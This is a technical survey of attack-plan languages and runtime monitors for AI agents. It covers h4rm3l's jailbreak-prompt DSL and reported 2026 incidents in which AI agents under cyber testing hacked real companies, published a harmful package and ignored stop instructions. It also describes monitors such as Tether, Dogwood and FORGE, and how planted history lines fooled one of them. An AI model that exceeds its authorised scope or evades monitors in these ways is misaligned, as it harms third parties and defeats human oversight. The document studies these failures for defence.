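A static checker could then follow every path through a plan. It would accept the four-node plan, which uses `mark` twice on machines in scope, and reject a plan that put `mark` in a loop with a counter of 4. If a plan finds its targets only during the run, a runtime monitor would have to check the "allowed" line before each action. The monitor would have to check the line and update `used` in one atomic step, or parallel branches could exceed the limit through the same race as in the containment playbook.

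The declarations also have to be true. A script labelled `mark(m1)` could still contact any machine, so the engine would have to run it in a sandbox that lets it contact only m1.

To clean up, the engine could save each action's undo step before starting the action, then carry out the saved steps in reverse order however the run ends. This wouldn't guarantee restoration, because m2 might go offline with the file on it. Some actions, such as deleting data that has no backup, can't be undone, and the simplest solution is to leave them out of the vocabulary.

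### Caldera and Attack Flow

Caldera, MITRE's open-source emulation tool, already has simple versions of some of these features. According to Caldera's *Basic Usage*, each action (an "ability") consists of a command and can have requirements, a timeout and a clean-up command. Clean-up commands run in reverse order after the operation, unless the operator skips them. In manual mode, a person approves or discards every command.

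Damodaran and Rowe describe Caldera as running a linear sequence of steps. That description fits its default planner, which works through a list, but other planners check again after each batch of commands for actions whose requirements are now met. *Bounty Hunter* therefore classifies Caldera as a tool that plans with conditions and reacts to unexpected results.

Caldera can also restrict its targets, using rules that allow or deny the values, such as addresses, that it fills into commands. An operator can use these rules to limit those addresses to one subnet. The rules are weaker than Cedar's in three ways. Caldera keeps any command that no rule denies, whereas Cedar denies requests by default. The order of Caldera's rules matters, because the last matching rule applies. The rules also cover only values that Caldera fills in, so they don't restrict an address written directly into a command.

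The attack server is part of the trusted base too, because anyone who takes it over can send commands to every machine running one of its agents. On its *Caldera* page, MITRE advises users to keep the server on a secure network and off the internet because its web interface isn't hardened. It also asks them to install a patch for a vulnerability disclosed in February 2025. In May 2026, MITRE (2026) announced that it was contributing Caldera to the Apache Incubator, the entry route for projects joining the Apache Software Foundation.

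Attack Flow, from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, is a format for describing attacks. It extends STIX, a standard format for sharing threat intelligence, and its formal specification is a JSON schema. As with CACAO, the schema doesn't define what happens when the steps run. The MuddyWater diagram with the ambiguous join is an attack flow, though another version of it marks the join with an explicit AND. *Vizualize, Understand, and Share with Attack Flow 3* (Haase, Carenzo and colleagues, 2025) reports that organisations from start-ups to multinationals use the format, including for red-teaming. Running such a flow in EL requires adding the scripts, the preconditions and the missing rules for joins.

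### h4rm3l, a language for testing AI models

Red-teaming an AI model means sending it prompts to find out whether it will produce harmful output despite its safeguards. Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *h4rm3l*, designed a DSL for this work. Its building blocks are transformations that take a text and return a changed text. Because the input and output have the same type, any block can follow any other, and a program is a chain of them:

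```
test prompt = f3(f2(f1(request)))
```

The program is separate from the request, so testers can apply the same chain to many requests and compare models fairly. The design also allows automated search, because a language model can propose new chains and software can score them. Doumbouya and colleagues found that the search did significantly worse when it could use only the two most general blocks and not the ones people had designed for particular transformations.

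h4rm3l programs are Python expressions, and one of the two general blocks accepts the source code of any Python function from text to text. This lets the language express every possible transformation of a text, but by Rice's theorem no checker can determine what every such function does. The type "text in, text out" doesn't prevent a function from deleting files on the tester's own computer while it rewrites a prompt, which is a real concern when a language model writes the code. Testers could run the programs in a sandbox. They could also remove that block, in which case the language would cover fewer tests, but a reviewer would have to check only the fixed library of blocks and not every new program.

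## The 2026 test incidents and the scope of automated red-teaming

Effects Language has no way to state which machines an attack plan must leave alone. Human red teams settle this before a test in a document called the *rules of engagement*, and software could read and enforce much of it. In 2026, AI agents under test broke into organisations that had not agreed to be tested. In most of the known cases, the agents' network was connected to the internet, though the testers believed it was sealed.

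### What rules of engagement contain

The rules start with written authorisation from someone entitled to give it. They list the targets, as well as the systems the team must not touch, such as a payment server or anything that belongs to a supplier. They also set the permitted methods, the dates of the test and the conditions for stopping early.

| Part | What a program can check | What a person has to judge |
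|---|---|---|
| Written authorisation | whether the signature is valid and the dates are current | whether the signer had the right to permit the test |
| Target list | whether an address is on the list | whether the address belongs to the client |
| Excluded systems | whether an address is on the list | whether the list is complete |
| Permitted methods | whether an action is in the vocabulary | whether a script does only what its label describes |
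| Stop conditions | whether time has run out or a server has stopped responding | whether the team has come across personal data or a real intruder |

Human testers can ask the client when they are unsure, but AI agents often work through hundreds of steps with nobody watching. Irregular, an Israeli start-up that tests models for AI developers, runs thousands of simulations before a model's release, usually within two or three days, according to its paper *Addressing Recent Incidents*. People can't check every step at that rate, so software has to check the parts it can.

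### Anthropic, Meta and Google

The incidents at all three companies happened in tests that Irregular built. Anthropic had authorised its Claude models to break into a fictional target on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, identifies two missing boundaries. A misunderstanding with Irregular had left the test machines connected to the internet, although Anthropic had told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access. The prompt also set no limits on where the models could look for the text.

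Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had got into real systems belonging to three organisations. It had stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, and began contacting the organisations on 27 July. The first two it reached had not noticed the intrusions.

That review missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic reported in September. Anthropic had found it while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that is to investigate all four incidents. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

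| Model | Runs | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | 1 | third parties that Anthropic has not named |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | a company with the same name as the fictional target, which lost user data and had records deleted |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | the owners of 15 systems that ran a harmful package the model had published, including a security company |
| Internal research model | 1 | one company, after the model had scanned about 9,000 targets |

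Anthropic paused external cyber tests of unreleased models, then resumed them under new requirements set out in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By default, the test environment has no outside connection except to the model, and testers verify this before every evaluation. They also confirm that the task is solvable, because agents often look elsewhere when it isn't. The prompt must list the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries. A monitor receives the same scope and ends any run that leaves it.

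Meta announced on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company, which Meta has not named. Meta had authorised a cybersecurity test in Irregular's sandbox, and Reuters (2026) attributes the model's unintended internet access to a configuration error by Irregular. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cites an unnamed source who said that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, also changed the company's internal systems. ComplexDiscovery notes that Meta has confirmed the break-in but not those changes.

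Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems during tests in May. One test asked the model to obtain information from a fictional company's software, in an environment that should have had no internet access. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), the fictional company shared its name with a real one. Google claims that the model stopped each time it recognised a company as real. Google says it had not disclosed the incidents publicly because they did no damage. It made sure the three companies knew, and Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* quotes Google's head of security engineering as saying that the company worked with Irregular on changes to the tests.

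Irregular traces all these disclosures to one problem in a single test scenario. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account that the three July incidents each involved a different scenario. The two companies agree about the open connection, which matters more for judging what a scope rule could have done.

Irregular disabled the affected test, reviewed its logs and expanded its manual checks. It puts the rate of such incidents below one in 10,000 advanced simulations, and Anthropic's six incidents in 141,006 are consistent with that rate. Testing a small sample of runs would therefore probably have missed the problem, although the open connection was easy to detect.

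### The UK AI Security Institute's count

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, authorised agents to solve a challenge on a simulated network and deliberately gave them internet access to download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

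| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The rate for Mythos 5 was about one run in five, but this doesn't reliably predict the rate elsewhere. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and later agents found and reused material it had left online, so the runs weren't independent. In some runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to believe the task had no solution within the intended scope.

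The people affected included the maintainer of an open-source project, who rejected a malicious code change, and other GitHub users. AISI found no evidence of lasting harm. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and ended all the runs within an hour, but it had no monitor on the test itself.

AISI had neither restricted the agents' internet connections nor told them to leave real people alone. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was surprised that AISI had used no network restrictions and found the outcome entirely unsurprising. AISI replies in effect that it already uses fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations. It is now adding them to these simulated networks, along with live monitoring, and it requires a specific justification for internet access.

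### A scope declaration with 254 addresses

Suppose a company wants an agent to test one part of its network but leave two important servers alone. It could declare the scope like this:

```
valid      2 November 2026, 09:00, to 6 November 2026, 17:00
allow      10.20.30.0 to 10.20.30.255
except     10.20.30.10     (domain controller)
           10.20.30.25     (backup server)
```

The last number of an address in this range can be anything from 0 to 255, which makes 256 addresses. Taking away the two exceptions leaves 254. A compiler can translate the declaration into a rule for a firewall, which uses the first line that matches a packet's destination:

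```
1   10.20.30.10                       drop
2   10.20.30.25                       drop
3   10.20.30.0 to 10.20.30.255        accept
4   any other destination             drop
```

This translation is simple enough to check for every address. IPv4, a version of the internet protocol, has 2³² = 4,294,967,296 possible addresses. Lines 1 and 2 drop one address each, line 3 accepts the remaining 254 in the range, and line 4 drops the other 4,294,967,040. The rule therefore accepts exactly the addresses that the declaration allows.

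Someone writing the rule by hand might put line 3 first, and the firewall would then accept all 256 addresses. A compiler can always put the exceptions first. It also has to make line 4 cover IPv6, since some firewalls keep separate rules for IPv4 and IPv6. When the test period ends, the system can delete line 3, and the firewall then drops everything.

The rule needs one more entry if the agent's software runs inside the test network and has to connect to a language model outside it. Anthropic's requirements allow for this connection and keep the access keys outside the test environment, where the agent can't read them.

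### Testing the network before the agent starts

A correct rule does nothing if an administrator installs it on the wrong firewall. A *pre-flight test* checks the real network by trying a few connections from the agent's machine before the agent starts.

| Destination | Result needed to start |
|---|---|
| 10.20.30.40, a test server in scope | answers |
| 10.20.30.10, the domain controller | no answer |
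| 10.20.30.25, the backup server | no answer |
| A server on the internet that the tester owns | no answer |

The first connection shows that the agent's machine is on the network. If its cable were unplugged, the other three attempts would also fail, and the boundary would look sound. The testers also have to confirm that the servers are running, by connecting to the outside server from a different network and to the two excluded servers from an authorised machine. Otherwise a failed connection might only mean that a server is switched off. Using their own outside server lets the testers check its logs for the connection attempt without disturbing anyone else.

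If the outside server responds, the run must not start. This test would probably have exposed the open connection behind the July incidents, because the test machines could reach the internet without breaking through any barrier. Anthropic lists careful validation of every path to the internet among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

One successful pre-flight test doesn't prove that every outside address is unreachable, because it tries a single address, with one kind of connection, at one moment. A web proxy might still forward requests, or an administrator might open the firewall an hour later. The proof about the four-line rule covers every address but relies on a description of the network. The two checks complement each other, and repeating the pre-flight test during long runs would be sensible.

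The test should also start from more than one machine. Machines in the same range usually exchange packets through a switch, bypassing the firewall. If the agent gains control of 10.20.30.40, lines 1 and 2 may no longer keep it from reaching the domain controller. The switches would have to enforce the exceptions too, using the kind of rule installed by the verified controller that Guha and colleagues built. Running the same four checks from 10.20.30.40 would show whether the switches enforce them.

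### Host names and addresses

A client may prefer to list its targets by name because names are easier to read than numbers. But packets carry addresses, so computers use the Domain Name System (DNS) to look up the address for a name, and the answer can depend on where the computer asks. Suppose the scope lists `files.orchard.example`, a fictional company's server that the testers have placed at 10.20.30.40, and a real company happens to use the same name.

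| Where the agent looks up the name | Address it receives | Check by name | Check by address |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test network's own DNS | 10.20.30.40 | allowed | allowed |
| The public DNS | 203.0.113.9, the real company's server | allowed | refused |

Irregular's test had much the same fault. The instructions gave the models the fictional company's name and the target's internal addresses. In most runs the models stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful they targeted the real domain with that name. Irregular normally checks that a fictional name is not already in use, but it had overlooked this little-known domain.

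It now plans to recheck names before each run, which lowers the risk of a clash with a newly registered domain. With the four-line rule in place, a clash would do no harm, because the firewall would drop packets to the real company whatever its name.

The address a domain name points to can also change during a test. If the firewall looks up each name only once, at the start, it enforces a fixed list of addresses that may go out of date. If it keeps looking names up, whoever controls a name's DNS record can change the scope without the client's consent.

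Address lists have weaknesses too. Hosting companies often put several customers' websites at one address, so permitting tests of that address permits tests of all of them. Cloud providers also reassign addresses from one customer to another. For a test of a public website, the client should list both the name and the address and check on the day of the test that the name still points to the address. The example avoids these problems because addresses beginning with 10 are private, and routers on the public internet don't carry packets to them.

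### What a scope language could have prevented

A declaration like the one above, compiled and correctly installed, would have stopped the Anthropic incidents, since every affected organisation was outside the test network. It would probably have stopped Meta's and Google's too, although both companies have published much less about theirs. Enforcing the rule wouldn't have required detecting an attack or working out what the model believed.

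A shared file would have helped if both companies had generated the firewall rule from it and refused to start until the pre-flight test passed. Their misunderstanding would then have made the test fail before any agent ran. A formal notation alone would have helped much less, because Anthropic had already declared that there was no internet access and the network didn't match that declaration.

Anthropic's original wording, "You do not have internet access", was also flawed because it describes the environment, so a model that finds a connection may conclude that it is part of the simulation. Anthropic now recommends instructions such as "You should not access the internet", which still apply if the tester is wrong about the network.

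Better prompts can't replace enforcement. Anthropic's researchers reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when they added clues that nobody had authorised it. Clearer evidence that the environment was real had no meaningful effect on Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how well such simulations predict behaviour on real systems, but even 30% is far too high for a prompt to be the only boundary.

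ANI's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that in October, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form on a live website despite instructions to stop before submission. Anthropic has since restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable.

A firewall rule has its own trusted base, including the software that enforces it. In July, OpenAI's agents reached the company Hugging Face from a test environment that was meant to be sealed, and Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes this to a previously unknown vulnerability. Even a correct scope declaration would have failed there, because the software enforcing the boundary was flawed. A pre-flight test that tried only ordinary connections would have missed the flaw. Anthropic now asks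 testers to have the model itself look for ways out first, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox.

The declaration can also be wrong. If someone types 10.20.31 instead of 10.20.30, the compiler will open the wrong part of the network, and only a person who knows which machines the client meant can notice the mistake. The four-line rule doesn't limit what an agent does inside the scope either, so the agent could still wipe a disk on any permitted machine it broke into.

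AISI's case is the hardest to handle with a list of permitted addresses. Its agents needed outside tools, and developers publish many of these on GitHub, where the most serious actions took place. A firewall that allows access to GitHub's addresses lets an agent both download a program and submit a malicious change to one. AISI could copy the necessary tools into the test network beforehand and close the connection. But Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet. Those tests need rules about actions as well as addresses, and a runtime monitor such as Dogwood or Tether to apply them at each step.

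## Dogwood and Tether, which check an AI agent's sequence of actions

A Cedar rule judges each request by itself, but some harmful sequences consist entirely of requests that look harmless. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, give an example with an AI agent that may read a company's list of servers and may upload status reports to GitHub, but must not upload the list. The agent runs three commands:

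```
1   upload scratch/report.txt to GitHub
2   copy data/servers.csv to scratch/report.txt
3   upload scratch/report.txt to GitHub
```

Commands 1 and 3 are identical, but the first uploads a harmless report and the third uploads the server list. A rule that checks one request at a time has to allow both or deny both.

Dogwood and Tether are monitors that take an AI agent's earlier actions into account. Dogwood logs the agent's actions, and its rules can search the log. Tether labels every file with the sensitivity of its contents and updates the labels as data moves.

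### Dogwood's rules about earlier events

AWS released Dogwood as open source in August 2026. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, Dogwood extends Cedar with a second kind of condition that can refer to earlier tool calls and their results. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy.

In an example from AWS's *Temporal policies*, an agent may sell shares only if an earlier action approved the same sale within the past hour. A rule for incident response could have the same form. This one, in slightly simplified notation, lets an agent restore a host only after saving the evidence from it:

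```
permit (principal, action == Action::"restore", resource)
when temporal {
    formerly within 12h
    Action::"collectEvidence"::response {
        input.host: context.input.host,
        output.saved: true
    }
};
```

The `host` line requires the earlier event and the current request to have the same host, so saving the evidence from w1 doesn't permit restoring w2. The word `response` means the earlier action was allowed and finished. AWS records a denied action as an error, which doesn't satisfy this condition. Other operators count events or add up amounts.

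A condition can look back at most 24 hours. If the evidence is older than that, the rule above refuses the restoration and the agent has to collect the evidence again, which is inconvenient but safe. A forbid rule, however, can allow an action it was meant to block. For example, if it blocks uploads of files copied from the server list, an agent can copy the list and upload the copy 25 hours later, when the copying is outside the window.

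AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, also keeps a separate history for each session, and the caller chooses the session's identifier. AWS warns that a limit on the number of calls therefore applies only within one session. On the four-host network, three alerts might start three sessions with one isolation each, and a limit of two isolations would not block the third.

Parallel calls can get around a limit even within one session. InfoQ describes AWS's example of an agent that may transfer at most $5,000 and starts three $2,000 transfers at once. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has completed yet. A rule that adds up requested transfers denies the third, because it would bring the total to $6,000. Parallel playbook branches have the same race condition, but here the rule's author can fix it by changing one word.

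### Why a log search misses long chains

Sistla and colleagues wrote Dogwood rules for the upload example. If the agent has a copying tool that reports its source and destination, a single rule can deny command 3. But the agent could copy the server list to `scratch/tmp.csv` and then copy that file to the report. The rule would allow the upload because the report's immediate source was `scratch/tmp.csv`, not the server list.

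A second rule can match two copies in a row, and a third rule can match three. Dogwood has no recursion, so a rule can't refer to itself to follow a chain of arbitrary length. If there are several ways to transfer data, each sequence of them also needs its own pattern. With three ways (copying, renaming and appending), covering chains of up to four steps takes 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 patterns, and none of them catches a chain of five steps. AgentCore allows only 25 temporal policies per policy engine, each with at most three temporal operators.

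A broader rule could forbid uploading any file written after the agent read the server list. It would catch chains of any length, but it would also block a harmless status file that the agent had copied from a public template.

The problem gets worse if the agent's only tool is a general command line, because the log then contains only the text of each command. A condition about a past command must match the command's exact text or use a wildcard for all of it. A rule that names the `cp` command in the example would miss the same copy made with `cat`. Strands Box, AWS's sandbox for Dogwood, improves on this with its own shell, which records the files each command reads and writes. Other programs, such as the archiving tool `tar`, run without these records.

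Dogwood also lacks one of Cedar's main advantages, automated analysis, because that analysis doesn't support temporal conditions. The solver that found the missing brackets in the isolation rule therefore couldn't compare two versions of the restoration rule. InfoQ reports that AWS made Dogwood a separate language because of this limitation. The published interpreter is for exploring and testing the language, not for production, although AgentCore offers temporal policies as a service. Anyone who builds their own version needs trustworthy timestamps, authenticated events and a durable log.

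### Labels that travel with the data

Tether comes from researchers at Google DeepMind, Google and two American universities. It uses *information-flow control*, an approach from the 1970s in which data carries a label and everything derived from that data inherits the label.

Each label in Tether's test policy has a confidentiality level (Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret) and an integrity value (Trusted or Untrusted). When data from two sources mixes, the result takes the more restrictive value of each. For example, combining a Sensitive, Trusted file with a Public, Untrusted one gives a Sensitive, Untrusted file.

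Tether also labels the agent's *context*, the text given to the language model as input. If the agent reads a Sensitive file, its context becomes Sensitive, because the model may repeat the file's contents. Copying a file doesn't add its contents to the context, so only the destination's label changes.

Tether describes everything an agent does with 11 abstract actions:

| Action | Effect on the labels |
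|---|---|
| read; receive from the network | adds the source's label to the context's |
| write | adds the context's label to the file's |
| create | gives the new file the context's label |
| delete | resets the file's label to the lowest |
| copy; concatenate; download to a file | gives the destination the labels of its sources |
| send; upload | none, because the policy checks the labels beforehand |
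| escalate privilege | none, but Tether records the new privilege level |

In a simplified rule for the example, the agent may upload a file only if both the file and the context are Public. At the start, the server list is Sensitive and everything else is Public.

| Command | Label of the report | Label of the context | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Upload the report | Public | Public | allow |
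| 2. Copy the server list to the report | changes from Public to Sensitive | Public | allow |
| 3. Upload the report | Sensitive | Public | deny |

If the agent copies the data through `scratch/tmp.csv`, the first copy makes that file Sensitive and the second makes the report Sensitive, so the same rule blocks the upload after any number of copies. The rule still allows the agent to upload the status file copied from a public template, because that file is Public.

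### Working out what a command did

To update the labels, Tether has to detect that command 2 is a copy. By Rice's theorem, no method can always determine this from a command's text. Tether therefore runs each command and observes it, without letting it change the real system yet.

The command runs on a temporary layer that sits over the real files and stores any changes separately. A tracing tool records the command's *system calls*, which are requests to the kernel for actions such as opening a file or sending data. The prototype uses strace, which is slow, but an eBPF program could replace it. A local proxy holds each outgoing network request until Tether has checked it.

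Tether then translates the system calls into abstract actions. If a program writes to a file after reading one other file, Tether treats the write as a copy. If the program has read several files, Tether treats the write as a concatenation. Tether can't determine whether the written data came from those files, so it assumes that it did. This causes some false alarms, but the opposite assumption would let an agent hide a copy inside a script.

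If the policy allows every action, Tether commits the changes to the real files. Otherwise it discards them. Network requests are harder to handle because a program may need a reply before it can continue, so the proxy decides whether to allow each request while the command is still running. If a command sends an allowed request and then breaks a rule, Tether can discard the file changes but can't take back the request.

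The trusted base includes the kernel, the tracing tool, the proxy and the translation into abstract actions. The researchers found gaps in the translation through testing and repaired them, but they have not proved the translation correct.

### A proof about every sequence of actions

The test policy has 24 rules, written in a small language inside Lean, the proof assistant that Cedar's developers also used. The prototype runs the same Lean definitions that the proofs are about, so there is no separate production version that might behave differently.

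Sistla and colleagues proved seven invariants of this policy. One is that an agent that has seen Sensitive, Secret or Untrusted data can't gain higher privileges. Another is that Secret data never reaches a host outside the local network. The easiest to prove is that Secret data never enters the agent's context, provided the context starts at Sensitive or lower.

The first part of the proof is about labels and uses induction on the number of actions. Suppose the context is at most Sensitive after n actions, and consider the next action.

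- If the policy denies the action, no label changes.
- If the agent reads a file, the policy allows it only if the file is at most Sensitive. The context's new level is the higher of the two, so it is also at most Sensitive.
- Receiving data from the network follows the same rule.
- The other nine actions don't change the context's label.

So the context is still at most Sensitive after n + 1 actions.

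This doesn't prove anything about the data, because a file with Secret contents might have the wrong label. The second part shows that data from a Secret file keeps a Secret label wherever it goes. Copying, for example, passes the label on. The agent also can't write Secret data from its context into a file with a lower label, because its context never contains any. If copying didn't pass the label on, only the second part of the proof would fail.

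A language model writes the proofs, and Lean checks every step. If an invariant is false, the model can instead look for a sequence of actions that breaks it, and Lean checks that too.

The seven proofs cover sequences of any length, while Cedar's analysis covers only single requests. But the proofs depend on the starting labels, so Tether will let the agent upload the server list if nobody has marked it as Sensitive.

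### Results on recorded runs

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on recorded runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. In the benign runs, an agent does an ordinary programming or administration task, and in the adversarial runs, it also pursues a harmful side task.

They compared Tether with Auto Mode, a feature of Claude Code in which a language model reviews commands before they run. They used Claude Sonnet 5 as the reviewer, once with the default rules and once with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

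| Monitor | Attacks blocked, MonitoringBenchHonest | Benign runs blocked, MonitoringBenchHonest | Attacks blocked, LinuxArena | Benign runs blocked, LinuxArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 |
| Auto Mode, default | 173 of 199 | 77 of 218 | 142 of 145 | 78 of 1,372 |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 164 of 199 | 32 of 218 | 143 of 145 | 23 of 1,372 |

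Overall, Tether blocked all 344 attacks and 4.7% of benign runs. Auto Mode blocked 91.6% of attacks and 9.7% of benign runs by default, and 89.2% of attacks and 3.5% of benign runs with Tether's policy. Both versions of Auto Mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts, because the command line doesn't show what a script does. On LinuxArena, however, Auto Mode with the policy missed two attacks and blocked only a third as many benign runs as Tether.

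Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 were changes to protected files such as `/etc/passwd` that the task hadn't requested, and seven were requests to hosts that the task hadn't listed. Asking the user could be reasonable in both cases. The other 17 involved reading confidential files, often by accident. For example, searching all files with `grep` also opens the confidential ones, so Tether has to treat the agent as having seen them.

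Even a false alarm rate of 4.7% is a burden when attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 is an attack, 10,000 runs contain ten attacks and cause about 470 false alarms.

The perfect score also depends on which runs counted. The researchers first excluded runs they couldn't replay, for example because they couldn't imitate an external service. They then counted a run as in scope only if all its actions ran in the foreground and Tether could capture and model them. This leaves out attacks that use background processes or databases, and attacks that are harmful only because of their content, such as sabotaging code in a file the agent is allowed to edit.

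According to the paper, 28.2% of the MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of the LinuxArena runs fall into this last group, which no formal monitor could judge. These percentages seem to be shares of the replayable runs that were out of scope, but the paper gives no counts. With a stricter policy that forbids all background processes and database access, Tether could intercept a further 36.3% of the MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 71.5% of the LinuxArena runs. That policy would also block legitimate uses, and the paper reports no false alarm rate for it.

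The results probably overstate the policy's performance somewhat for another reason. The researchers developed the policy with a language model by repeatedly testing drafts on benchmark runs and improving the rules. They didn't use the harmful side tasks when setting labels for each task, but they had still adjusted the shared rules to these benchmarks. A test on a third benchmark, with the rules unchanged, would be more convincing.

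### FORGE and recursive rules

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, take a route between Dogwood and Tether. Their monitor, FORGE, keeps a record of events, as Dogwood does, but its rules can follow a chain of any length. They use Datalog, the recursive logic language on which Rego builds. Here is one of their policies in words:

```
e is tainted       if  e is untrusted input
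e is tainted       if  e depends on an event that is tainted
e has a secret     if  e is sensitive input
e has a secret     if  e depends on an event that has a secret
deny action a      if  a sends data outside, is tainted and has a secret
```

The second and fourth lines refer to themselves, which Dogwood's rules can't do. FORGE stores messages, tool calls and results as a graph that links each event to the later events it may have influenced. Datalog always reaches a decision on a finite graph. The tradeoff is that checks on the policy itself can be incomplete, as with Rego.

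FORGE is also fast enough to check every action. With 32 agents running at once, the monitor typically took 0.19 milliseconds to decide.

A test of a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in the data an agent reads, shows how much the choice of policy matters. In every row below, the system also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence.

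| Added defence | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| A language model selects the permitted tools | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE with a strict information-flow policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE with a provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The strict policy forbids any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted text. The provenance policy checks whether the user requested the action and where each of its arguments came from. It stopped almost as many attacks as the strict policy and let the agent complete nearly twice as many tasks. The share of ordinary tasks completed was still about 21 percentage points lower than with no added defence.

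These tests used live agents rather than a replay, so the agents could respond to a refusal. In another test, a group of agents had to get a supervisor's approval before querying a drug database. In 15 trials, they made 40 unauthorised queries without FORGE and none with it. When FORGE refused a query, the agent asked for approval and tried again. All 15 answers were correct in both cases.

Palumbo and colleagues say their guarantee holds only if FORGE intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect and gives the policy correct facts. The first condition fails if a program opens a network connection without using the tools or libraries that FORGE watches. Tether's tracing of system calls is meant to catch such connections. But Tether follows data only on the machine where it runs, while FORGE can follow messages between several agents.

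### What the recorded history leaves out

The reliability of a rule about past actions depends on the record of those actions. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* with an existing monitor, MonPoly. Its rules use metric first-order temporal logic, which also underlies Dogwood's operators. They applied five general rules to recorded runs from AgentDojo and from STAC, a collection of attacks made up of harmless-looking steps, and did not run any agents themselves. A typical rule allowed an agent to delete something only after an approval.

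The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks with GPT-4o and 71.8% of the STAC attacks. They also flagged 36 of 123 benign AgentDojo runs (29.3%), which is far too many for automatic blocking. A formally verified version of the monitor flagged the same 347 STAC attacks, so the monitor itself doesn't seem to be at fault.

The cause was missing information. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contained an approval, and only six of the 483 STAC attacks did. Without recorded approvals, a rule that requires approval before deletion flags every deletion, as a list of forbidden words would. AgentDojo couldn't have recorded approvals, because its user gives only one instruction, at the start. In τ-bench, a benchmark in which the user and the agent converse, 52.5% of runs contained the user's permission before the agent changed anything. None of the three attack collections in the study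 recorded real times, so rules such as "within the past hour" couldn't be tested on them.

More specific rules struck a better balance between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, flagging every transfer caught 79.2% of successful attacks but also flagged 44% of benign runs. Flagging only transfers to accounts that hadn't appeared in the user's earlier payments caught 70% of attacks and flagged 24% of benign runs.

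But an attacker can exploit this rule by writing into the history. Kekatos and colleagues added to each flagged banking run one line formatted to make the attacker's account look like an earlier payee. The monitor then accepted 94% of the transfers it had previously flagged. They fixed this by trusting an account number only if a lookup the agent had actually made had returned it. After that, none of the planted lines worked, and the rule caught as many attacks as before. An attacker who controls the system that answers the lookup could still get through.

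### When the task is to read secrets or change protected files

Tether's test policy suits a coding assistant, which has little reason to read password files or edit system settings, but incident responders and red teams do both as part of their work.

Suppose a response agent has to remove a malicious file, `/etc/cron.d/update`, that restarts malware every hour. Tether's policy protects that folder, but an administrator can put the file on a list of exceptions for the task. The exception applies only while the agent's context is Trusted and at most Internal. The administrator has labelled the file Untrusted, because an attacker wrote it. Whether the agent can remove it then depends on the order of its actions:

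| Order | First action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read first | reads the file, so the context becomes Untrusted | tries to delete the file: denied | |
| Copy first | copies the file to an evidence folder, so the context stays Trusted | deletes the file: allowed | reads the copy, so the context becomes Untrusted |

The second order works and also preserves the evidence. But if the agent learns from the copy that another file in the same folder is malicious, it can't delete that file, because none of Tether's actions lowers the context's label again. The proof guarantees this outcome, since one of the seven invariants is that an agent never changes protected files after seeing Untrusted data. This rule is sensible for a programmer's assistant but wrong for an agent cleaning up after an attack.

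Sistla and colleagues mention two standard actions that they left out because their policy didn't need them. *Endorsing* marks data as trusted, and *declassifying* lowers its confidentiality. Both would have to be restricted to a person or a small checked program, because an agent that could endorse its own instructions would have no restrictions left. For example, one agent could read the malicious files and propose a list of deletions. An analyst would endorse the list, and a second agent that had never seen the files would make the deletions.

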